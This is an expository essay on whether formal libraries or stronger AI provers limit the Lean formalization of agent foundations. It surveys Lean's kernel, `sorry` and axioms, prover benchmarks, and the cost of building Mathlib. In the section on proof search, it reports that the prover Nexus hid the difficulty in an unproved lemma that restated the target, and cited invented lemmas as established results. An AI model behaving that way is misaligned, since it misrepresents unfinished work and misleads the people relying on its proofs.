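# Formal Libraries or Stronger Provers: What Limits the Formalization of Agent Foundations

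## What formalizing a theorem involves and how to tell which part limits it

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason about themselves, make decisions, cooperate with one another and accept correction from outside. Researchers in the field write their definitions and proofs for human readers. Formalizing this work means rewriting it as code so that a computer can check every logical step. In 2026 AI systems became good enough at this to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but three things may limit what they can formalize in agent foundations. New proofs may lack libraries of already checked mathematics to build on, the AI systems that search for proofs may still be too weak, or the field's own definitions may not be ready to be formalized.

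Agent foundations is broader than its name suggests. Iliad's *Announcing*, the call for a 2026 conference on the subject, lists decision theory, learning theory, causality, world models and logical induction among the topics. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the field's obstacles, describes a difficulty common to much of the field. Traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment and give it a complete model of that environment. An agent that is part of the world has to fit its model inside the world it is modelling and reason about itself as another physical system made of parts. Typical results and theories include Löb's theorem (an older result in mathematical logic), its version for proofs of limited length, the theorem that two copies of a program named FairBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and logical induction. Levine (2026), in *Math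 for AI safety*, presents all of these to mathematicians from other fields.

### What a proof assistant checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has too many steps to do by hand, so a program called a proof assistant does it. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

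In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text where a number belongs. People usually generate these expressions with tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", rather than write them by hand.

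The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks the finished expression, and according to Lean's reference manual it does nothing else. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to produce a proof, but it cannot get a false one accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works, says that a reader who wants to believe a proof can ignore any bugs in the search that found it. Likewise, the mistakes a prover (an AI system that produces proofs for a proof assistant) makes during its search don't matter if the kernel accepts the result.

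Kernels do have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which a programmer published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeating a simple rule on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, so users can check the same proof with all of them. Kernel errors are a real but small risk, and they explain very little about why one field has more formalized theorems than another.

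A short example shows what the code looks like. This is Euclid's theorem on prime numbers as it stands in Mathlib, the main community-built library of mathematics for Lean:

```
theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim that has a proof, and `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` is its name, with `Nat` short for the natural numbers. The brackets introduce a variable. In `(n : ℕ)`, the colon means "is a" and `ℕ` is the type of natural numbers, including 0, so n can be any natural number. The colon after the brackets separates the name and variable from the claim. There, `∃ p,` means "there exists a p such that", `≤` means "is less than or equal to", `∧` means "and", and `Prime p` means that p is prime, a property Mathlib defines elsewhere. The whole line means that for every natural number n there is a prime at least as large as n,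 so there are infinitely many primes. In the source file, `:=` comes next, followed by the proof.

That proof takes only a few lines because it uses other people's work. It sets p to be the smallest factor, apart from 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One lemma in the library shows that such a factor is always prime. Another shows that if p were no larger than n, it would divide n!. It would then also have to divide 1, which no prime does. Without the library, someone would first have to define primes, factorials and divisibility, and then prove each of those lemmas. A library supplies checked definitions and lemmas that later proofs can cite without repeating them. Lean's page on Mathlib compares proving theorems without one to writing software without a programming language's standard libraries.

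Two devices let an author continue without a proof. The first is the word `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean, opens with the claim that 2 = 2 followed by `sorry`, and the code compiles with a warning. Authors use `sorry` constantly while they work because it lets them write all the statements of a theory first and fill in the proofs afterwards. A finished proof should not contain it, because `sorry` will "prove" any statement, even a false one.

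The second device is an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and any author can declare more. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, shows that declaring a false statement as an axiom allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but it tracks which axioms a proof uses. A single command prints the list, including any use of `sorry`. The command is worth running because, as Lean's guidance on validating proofs warns, the editor shows its marks of approval beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`.

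Adding an axiom is sometimes reasonable. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat archive, could imagine a proof that isolates one important earlier result, too hard to verify in Lean, and assumes it. But he thinks every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". In agent foundations, an author could assume Löb's theorem and prove in an afternoon that two FairBots cooperate, but the result would hold only if the assumption is correctly stated and true. The author would avoid having to build the underlying theory, but anyone relying on the result would have to check that theory some other way.

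### Four tasks, and two meanings of "prove"

Formalizing a theorem involves choosing the definitions, writing the statement, building the supporting theory and proving the target.

Choosing definitions takes judgement. An agent might be defined as a function from observations to actions, a program whose source code other programs can read, or a probability distribution over ways of behaving. Lean will accept any of these, and a theorem about one does not automatically carry over to another. Mathematicians settled the definition of a prime number long ago, but some of the definitions in agent foundations are still open. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that the field's methods are almost exclusively mathematical but that its researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones".

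The statement comes next, and when the definitions exist it may take one line, as Euclid's theorem does. A statement can compile and still mean something its author did not intend, so somebody has to read it carefully. Writing the statement is also separate work from proving it. Lean's tool Comparator keeps the two in different files. A trusted "challenge" file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a "solution" file contains the proof. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem and that the solution uses only permitted axioms, so a person can write the challenge and leave the solution to a machine.

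Supporting theory is everything that must exist before anyone can state and prove the target theorem. The statement alone may need a great deal of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes a draft formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The draft needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib lacked several of the definitions involved. Many definitions in advanced mathematics also require proofs. For example, to define an operation on classes of objects, an author must first show that the result does not depend on which member of the class one picks.

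*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence as a tower, using plane geometry as its example. The bottom layer contains points, relations such as lying on the same side of a line, and the axioms that govern them. Angles and triangles are defined from these. The next layer contains notation, lemmas and tactics, and theorems like Pythagoras's sit on top. This position paper argues that where no mature library exists, building the lower layers is the main work, and that translating single statements looks easy only because somebody else has already built those layers. The past projects it cites support this view. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a modern theorem in Lean, had to formalize substantial parts of a young field called condensed mathematics before it could state its target theorem. But those were mostly human projects, and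 work that takes people a long time may not take a machine long. A library lemma is itself a theorem with a proof, so a prover that can prove target theorems can, in principle, prove lemmas too.

The last task, proving the target, can mean writing a version of an existing paper proof that the kernel accepts, or finding a proof when nobody knows one. Hales's milestones for 2026 include both. Anthropic's AI took 11 days to turn a three-decade-old published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. OpenAI announced a new result, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an applied force, together with a Lean version.

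A theorem with a known proof can be formalized loosely or strictly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish producing any proof that Lean accepts, for a statement already translated correctly, from translating a whole text with its definitions and its actual arguments. They argue that the second is much harder, and that success at the first does not show that the written proof was right, since the machine may have found a different one. Any accepted proof of the right statement is enough to count a theorem of agent foundations as formally established, but a researcher who wants to know whether a published argument is correct needs the stricter kind of formalization.

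What a library can do also depends on whether a proof is already known. For example, Levine poses the open problem of how much longer a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be than a proof of its hypothesis. A better library would spare an author from reproving old facts when writing the answer in Lean, and would help a prover test candidates, but a person or a prover would still have to find the argument.

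### What it means to be the bottleneck

The bottleneck here is the input whose improvement would add the most formalized theorems if the other inputs stayed fixed. It is not necessarily the task that takes longest.

Suppose that a theorem with a known proof takes 100 days to formalize: 10 for the definitions, 85 for the supporting theory and 5 for the final proof. Once the definitions exist, writing the statement takes minutes. The table shows the effect of various improvements.

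| Improvement | Definitions | Supporting theory | Final proof | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 85 | 5 | 100 |
| Final proof goes twice as fast | 10 | 85 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| A library already holds 80% of the supporting theory | 10 | 17 | 5 | 32 |
| A prover does the supporting theory and the final proof at a tenth of the cost | 10 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Both the library and the prover | 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 12.2 |

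Doubling the speed of the final proof saves little time, so a prover that did only that would help much less than a library. A prover that can also build the supporting theory saves 81 days, compared with the library's 68, and doesn't require anyone to write the library first. Much of the disagreement over whether to build libraries or wait for better provers arises because people have different ones of these two provers in mind.

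The library and the prover are largely substitutes, because both reduce the same 85 days of work. The library saves 68 days on its own, but only 6.8 once the prover exists. An estimate of a library's value made when provers were weak can therefore be correct at the time and badly out of date a year later. The library also reduces what the prover saves, though by a smaller proportion, from 81 days to 19.8.

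When one bottleneck is relieved, another task becomes the bottleneck. At the start, halving the time spent on supporting theory would save 42.5 days, while halving the time spent on definitions would save only 5. Once the prover has brought the total down to 19 days, halving the time spent on definitions still saves 5 days, but halving what remains of the supporting theory saves only 4.25. Definitions are now the bottleneck by a narrow margin, although they are no harder than before. They take up more than half of the total, and no prover confined to the other two tasks, however fast, could bring the total below 10 days.

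Another weakness of the example is that it treats the theorem in isolation. Suppose instead that ten theorems share the same definitions and supporting theory. The shared part takes 95 days once and the ten final proofs take 50, so the whole set takes 145 days, or 14.5 per theorem. Doubling the speed of the final proofs now saves 25 of those 145 days, about a sixth, compared with a fortieth for the single theorem.

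## What provers achieve when the definitions are supplied

A prover's task is easiest when someone has already stated the theorem in Lean using definitions from the library. The prover then only has to replace the word `sorry` with a proof. Most published prover scores measure this task, which took the last 5 days of the 100-day example above. Scores rose so fast between 2024 and 2026 that provers now solve nearly all the problems in the standard competition benchmarks.

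### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof, built at Google DeepMind, was the core of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. A position consists of the available facts and the remaining goals, and a move is a Lean tactic. In a proof of Euclid's theorem, one move is to let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1. Lean either rejects the move or returns a new position, and the game ends when no goals remain. AlphaProof loses a point for each move, which favours short proofs. If a move splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts towards the score, so AlphaProof learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

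A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The developers trained it first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Mathlib was therefore training material as well as a source of lemmas.

The network then needed problems to practise on, but people had formalized far too few. The developers adapted Google's Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had formalized by hand. It turned roughly 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong, and in a test on 50 olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right at the first try. These errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that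 AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. But someone who wants a particular theorem formalized needs a correct translation.

AlphaProof trains mainly by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. A scheduler selects statements to prove or disprove, prioritising those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Lean checks each result, the network trains on the successes, and the improved network tries again. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days.

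To prove a new theorem, AlphaProof searches a tree of possible tactic sequences, concentrating on the branches the network rates highly. When a goal splits into parts, it works on the hardest unproved part first, because the proof needs all of them.

If the search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original by reinforcement learning. On a held-out set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, AlphaProof solved 39.4% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 56.1% when it also trained on variants, at 500 TPU-days per problem.

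Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three of the five olympiad problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

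Experts wrote the Lean statements for those five problems by hand, immediately after the contest released the problems. Four of them also required finding an answer, such as all functions with a given property, before there was anything to prove. Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford the training and that days of computing per problem is slow. More important here, competition problems draw on a "fixed library of mathematical concepts", whereas research keeps adding new concepts, a kind of theory building they leave to future work. Gaps in Mathlib mattered even at the olympiad. AlphaProof did not attempt geometry because Mathlib supported olympiad-style geometry poorly, and for the other subjects the developers added some definitions, new tactics and about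 100 elementary theorems.

### From subgoals to finished benchmarks

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, took a different route. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had one model plan the proof and a smaller one fill in the steps. The planner, a general-purpose model called DeepSeek-V3, first reasons in ordinary language. It then writes an outline in Lean in which each step is a claim with its proof left out. For Euclid's theorem, such an outline could look like this:

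```
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  have h1 : Nat.Prime (Nat.minFac (Nat.factorial n + 1)) := sorry
  have h2 : n ≤ Nat.minFac (Nat.factorial n + 1) := sorry
  exact ⟨_, h2, h1⟩
```

Each `have` introduces and names an intermediate claim, or subgoal. `Nat.factorial n` is n!, and `Nat.minFac` returns the smallest factor other than 1. The claim `h1` is that this factor is prime, and `h2` is that it is at least n. The last line combines them to prove the theorem, and Lean infers which number the underscore stands for.

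The smaller model then tries to prove each `sorry` as a separate theorem and may use the earlier claims as assumptions. If it proves them all, the results combine into a complete proof. The developers collected hundreds of these proofs, for problems that the smaller model could not solve in one piece, and used them to start training the final prover.

That prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn mostly from high-school competitions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. On PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems, it solved 49 of 658. Both were record scores at the time.

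Neither benchmark now separates the best systems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, left out miniF2F because modern models essentially saturate it. PutnamBench has grown to 672 problems, and *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compiled its reported results up to 13 November 2026. The table shows some of these results, together with those of the two earlier systems.

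| System | PutnamBench problems solved | Reported cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) | 7.4% | not reported |
| AlphaProof (November 2025) | 56.1% of a held-out part | 500 TPU-days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | 86.5% | about $300 (outside estimate) |
| Leanstral 1.5 (2026) | 87.5% | $4 |
| Aleph Prover (2026) | 100% | $74 |
| Forall (2026) | 100% | $3.52 |
| NEAR AI (2026) | 100%, after repairing two statements | $0.17 |
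| EUREKA (2026) | 99.7% | $0.17 |

The developers count costs in different ways, so only large differences in cost mean much. EUREKA, a public proving service, solved all but two problems. It runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, with no extra training for theorem proving. Its cost of 17 cents includes failed attempts.

Old Putnam problems have published solutions that a model may have seen in training, so a new contest is a better test. In the blog post *Updates*, gasstationmanager, who works at Axiom, reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, with each proof formalized in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists the same score for Numina-Lean-Agent and 11 of 12 for Seed-Prover 1.5.

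Moalla and colleagues later solved all 12 with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, for $565 in total. AxiomProver and several other systems solved all six problems at the 2026 olympiad, whereas AlphaProof had solved three in 2024.

The specialized machinery has become less important. Moalla and colleagues' system, h1, is a simple loop in which a general model edits a Lean file, reads the errors, looks things up in Mathlib and tries again. After each rejected proof, the model writes itself a summary and continues until a checker accepts the result or the money runs out. It gets no instructions on how to divide up the proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or beyond, and 78 of 100 formalized research conjectures that people had already settled.

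Scores are much lower on other tests. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested provers on undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields. The best score in their main comparison was 21.9%, while GPT-5.4 on its own scored 10.6%. Results varied widely by field. They found that models often produced a promising approach but could not turn it into valid Lean.

However, most of the specialized provers in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and results depend heavily on the set-up around the model. When Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems, it solved 18 in an older loop and 69 in h1 with the same budget per problem. A low score for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence about what it can do with good tools.

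### Open problems

Open problems, unlike competition problems, are not known to have short solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reported the first large test of formal provers on open problems. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that contains the definitions and the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs and add them to a shared pool. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by how promising they look, and the better ones become starting points for new attempts. AlphaProof helps fill individual gaps.

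The team ran Nexus on 353 formalized problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved 9. One of these, open since 1996, concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a whole number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every sufficiently large N. Nexus proved that they don't.

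Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had written the Lean statements of these conjectures, and people reviewed the ones that Nexus proved.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the other 344, which the team describes as a significant investment in itself. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine solved statements come from seven numbered problems, because some are parts or variants, and that only four of those problems were resolved unambiguously. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that obscure problems are not necessarily difficult.

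After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a basic agent on the nine problems the full system had solved. In this agent, Gemini wrote proofs and Lean checked them, without the shared pool or AlphaProof. Surprisingly, it also solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the hardest problems, but about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent with smaller models. Much of the success therefore came from the strength of the general model.

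The team tested the basic agent only on problems that the full system had already solved, which weakens this comparison. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) later filled part of the gap by running general models with simple tools on all 492 OEIS conjectures. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the best model resolved 147, more than three times as many as Nexus, at a similar cost per success. That model was about three months newer than the one Nexus used, which probably explains some of the difference. With $200 per conjecture, another model resolved 44 of a random sample of 100. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, so these rates don't carry over to problems that experts have worked on for years.

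Adamczewski and Bloom's test is better for problems of that kind. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five, but the whole effort cost over $220,000.

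By December 2026, larger AI efforts had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. One of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved dates from 1931. Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem, and the model disproved it. Adamczewski and Bloom also list OpenAI's May disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry and a July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues. Results from a budget of $300 per problem therefore don't show the most that AI can do.

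### Is proof search still the limit?

In all of the Lean tests above, the prover began with a definite statement and usually with every definition it needed. The results are strong evidence about search, the ability to find a proof of a well-posed statement, but poor evidence about building missing theory, because people who make benchmarks tend to leave out whatever the library cannot express. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, could use only conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Yuan and colleagues set aside 23 of their 321 problems because Mathlib lacked the necessary material. Some candidate problems in the geometry of curved spaces, for instance, could not yet be stated at all.

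One benchmark, StochBench, does include such cases in a limited way. It covers graduate-level probability, and about three quarters of its 450 targets involve objects that Mathlib does not define. Its makers listed the properties of each missing object as assumptions, as one might assume Löb's theorem in order to prove that two FairBots cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues report that EUREKA proved 111 of the 114 targets whose definitions were available (97%) and 243 of the other 336 (72%). They suggest that missing definitions explain most of the difference. That is plausible, but the targets about undefined objects may also be harder mathematics. EUREKA did not have to construct the objects for either group.

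There is a good case that proof search no longer limits the formalization of agent foundations. Many of the field's theorems already have written proofs, and finding a Lean version of a known argument should usually be easier than solving an open problem. At EUREKA's price, proving a thousand lemmas of Putnam difficulty would cost about $170. The field also doesn't need its own specialized prover, since general models in simple loops do as well as elaborate systems on most tests, and each new model improves the results. If a clearly stated lemma costs cents to prove, the scarce input must be the definitions and statements.

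The best reply is that search looks this cheap only where a good library already exists. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their successes concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is mature. Elsewhere, a prover may find the right argument but still have to rebuild standard results that Mathlib lacks, which Adamczewski and Bloom warn can take more work than the argument itself.

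Provers can fail even when a theorem has a known proof. FormalQualBench consists of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, which presumably have textbook proofs, and h1's best model proved only 14 of them.

Somebody also has to choose the thousand lemmas, and provers have been unreliable at that. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of Nexus's failures and found that it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In several other cases, it relied on invented lemmas that it described as established results. Lean's checks kept these failures from passing as proofs but could not supply the missing lemmas.

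On this view, search is still a limit, but finding the right intermediate results is harder than proving them. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that AI can organize such work on a very large scale when a published proof guides it, but a theory with unsettled definitions offers much less guidance.

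## What large human-built libraries cost

The provers in the previous section did best where Mathlib was strong, and people have been building Mathlib since 2017. It had 140,000 lines of code by 2020 and about 2 million by October 2025, according to *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025). Large projects that use Mathlib also give some idea of how much more work a project takes when part of the theory it needs is missing.

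The table shows Mathlib's growth since 2022. Its figures come from *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022), *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), Rothgang's 2025 talk, and Rothgang's later talk, *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to the library, and maintainers are the people who can accept one.

| Date | Lines of code | Theorems | Contributors | Maintainers | Open pull requests |
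|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | about 1 million | 99,058 | 275 | 25 | over 500 |
| August–October 2025 | about 2 million | 230,000 | 650 | 26 | about 1,500 |
| August 2026 | not given | 285,000 | 770 | 28 | not given |

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the work, thought it could take a year or more. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he feared other mathematicians would be unimpressed by the result, since they already trusted Scholze, and asked him to vouch publicly for its importance. Scholze did so on 5 December in the post *Liquid tensor experiment*, writing that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. He wrote that "being 99.9% sure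 is not enough" for a theorem this fundamental.

The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, which Clausen and Scholze had started developing two years earlier because algebra and topology (the mathematics of closeness) are hard to combine. For example, we can make a second copy of the real numbers in which no number counts as close to any other. Sending each number in this copy to itself in the ordinary real numbers matches the two sets one to one. In algebra, such a map normally means that two objects are the same, but these two differ in which numbers are close. Condensed sets avoid the problem by describing an object through the maps into it from certain test objects, called profinite sets. The infinite decimal expansions 0.a₁a₂a₃… form a profinite set, and gluing together expansions of the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns it into the interval from 0 to 1.

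The theorem concerns a space of measures on a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V, which is a kind of vector space. It states that the Ext groups, a series of groups computed from these two spaces, are all zero from the first onwards. The first Ext group classifies the ways of combining the two spaces into a larger one, so if it is zero, only the obvious way exists. In Lean, the conclusion is `Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0`.

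That line depended on a great deal of theory. Ext makes sense only in an abelian category, which is a collection of objects and maps where the usual tools of algebra work. According to the Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Scott Morrison defined Ext for a broad class of abelian categories, and Adam Topaz proved that a large family of categories is abelian, including the one that contains condensed abelian groups. The team also had to show that this category has enough objects of a special kind, called projectives, for Ext to be defined there. Computing with Ext required other standard results, such as the snake lemma. Almost none of this is specific to Scholze's theorem.

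The team first tackled a technical statement about normed groups, to which the main theorem reduces, without waiting for the general theory. Topaz later recalled, in a discussion started by Tao (2023), *Welcome!*, that the definitions for this first target were ready very early, but that Ext and even condensed sets had no definitions for a long time. In the meantime, contributors used `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing definitions and stated how the objects should behave. They proved the first target by June 2021, six months after the challenge. Building the surrounding theory and reducing the main theorem to that target took another 13 months.

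The team also changed the proof because of a gap in the library. Scholze's argument used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team instead used a simpler construction due to MacLane, which required a new lemma that they had not found in the literature.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was finished on 14 July 2022. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) credits Commelin with leading the project, Scholze with mathematical support throughout, and Topaz with vast amounts of the algebra and condensed mathematics. It also lists 16 other people who worked on the formalization. The original proof needed only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026).

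In *blogpost*, a chat thread started by Commelin (2022), Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of code, of which 78,702 were not blank. Brasca, who worked on the project, reports that over 32,000 lines were in a folder of general material intended for Mathlib. That is about two fifths of the non-blank lines. The real share of general theory was larger, because the team had already moved some of its work into Mathlib before it became impossible to do so alongside the main project.

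Even so, the team started with a large advantage in Mathlib, which supplied 18,173 (73%) of the 24,780 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the finished proof depends on. Only 5,525 were unique to the project.

### A theorem in three weeks

Formalizing the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem took 22 days. The theorem is about sets of n-bit strings, which are added position by position without carrying. If such a set A is a subspace, which here means that it is non-empty and closed under addition, then the sums of two members of A are just the members of A again. The theorem deals with sets that come close to this. The project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, states that if there are at most K times as many sums as members of A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A can cover A.

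Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao shared their proof on 9 November 2023, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Tao called for volunteers to formalize it on 13 November and announced on 5 December that Lean had accepted the proof. The volunteers worked from a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof broken into small lemmas with their dependencies marked, so many people could work at once without understanding the whole argument. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Tao estimates that he wrote only about 5% of the code.

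Mathlib had much more of the background for this theorem, but not all of it. It had the measure theory and basic probability, but the project had to develop the inequalities the proof needed for Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a random quantity is. Tao predicted at the start that the appendix on entropy would be the hardest part of the 28-page paper. Rémy Degenne wrote over 5,000 lines for the project, all on entropy rather than the main argument. Tao later found that the most interesting mathematics had been fairly easy to formalize, while "obvious" technical steps took longest.

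In the same discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said that a combinatorics paper can contain good new ideas while "flying relatively close to the axioms", whereas one in algebraic number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. This difference helps explain the contrast with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because Scholze's theorem also depended on a lot of earlier theory, much of it missing from Mathlib.

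The contrast fits the view that a library saves a great deal of work, but the projects differed in too many other ways to measure how much. The Liquid Tensor theorem concerned more complicated objects, and its blueprint was developed alongside the code. Tao's volunteers had a newer version of Lean and could learn from earlier projects. There were also unusually many of them, which Commelin attributed partly to the fame of the result and its authors. These projects aren't typical either, because people chose them for being important and looking feasible, and stalled projects are less likely to leave a detailed history.

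Participants' reports about their own projects are better evidence. In both cases, much of the work went into general prerequisites. The project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series, was similar. Its 28 contributors finished in 2025 after writing 35,000 to 40,000 lines of code, which Rothgang says include many basics of harmonic analysis suitable for Mathlib.

However, all three projects relied mainly on human labour, so they are a better guide to how much theory a theorem needs than to how much work it takes to formalize that theory now.

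The projects also allow a rough estimate of the labour in Mathlib itself. The number of contributors doesn't help much because, as Baanen and colleagues note, many are volunteers or work on it as a side project. By Brasca's count, about 15 people worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment. If all of them had worked full-time for its 19 months, they would have put 24 person-years into 79,000 lines. At that rate, Mathlib's 2 million lines would take about 600 person-years. At Degenne's pace of 5,000 lines in three weeks, they would take about 23 person-years.

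These figures are rough calculations, not published estimates. The first is probably too high per line, since few of the team are likely to have worked full-time. The second is surely too low because it leaves out review and rewriting.

### Why a good library is slow to build

Library code has to fit with the rest of the library and support proofs that nobody has written yet, while code for one theorem only has to support that theorem. For example, Tao listed four levels of generality for the definition of entropy, ranging from random quantities with finitely many values on a finite probability space to those with possibly infinitely many values on any probability space. His theorem needed only the simplest level. Bhavik Mehta had already formalized part of that case for another project, but had not added it to Mathlib because he thought the library should have the general version.

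Mathlib's definitions tend to be general so that each can serve many fields. For instance, it has no separate definition of a vector space, which it treats as a special case of a broader object called a module. Rothgang says that its definition of a manifold, roughly a curved space, is more general than any textbook's. Such a general definition takes longer to find, and users who know only the textbook version may not recognize it.

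Authors also discover problems with a definition only after other code depends on it. Brasca gives an example from algebra. One can multiply the polynomial 1 + X by 3 either by adding three copies of it or by multiplying each coefficient by 3. The answers are equal, but Lean did not treat the two operations as the same by definition, so a user could get stuck trying to prove that 3 · (1 + X) = 3 · (1 + X), with a different multiplication on each side. To fix this, Sébastien Gouëzel built multiplication by natural numbers into one of the basic definitions of algebra. The change added 1,010 lines, removed 671 and affected 117 files.

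Changes like this can break any project that depends on Mathlib. The Liquid Tensor team used a fixed version and had to update its code periodically, which it found very difficult after one six-month gap. Lean also changed, and between 2021 and 2023 the community moved Mathlib to Lean 4, which is in practice a different language. A program did much of the translation, but the main phase still took ten months for about a million lines. The move left over 5,000 notes marking places where a faithful translation had failed, and about 1,500 remained in August 2025.

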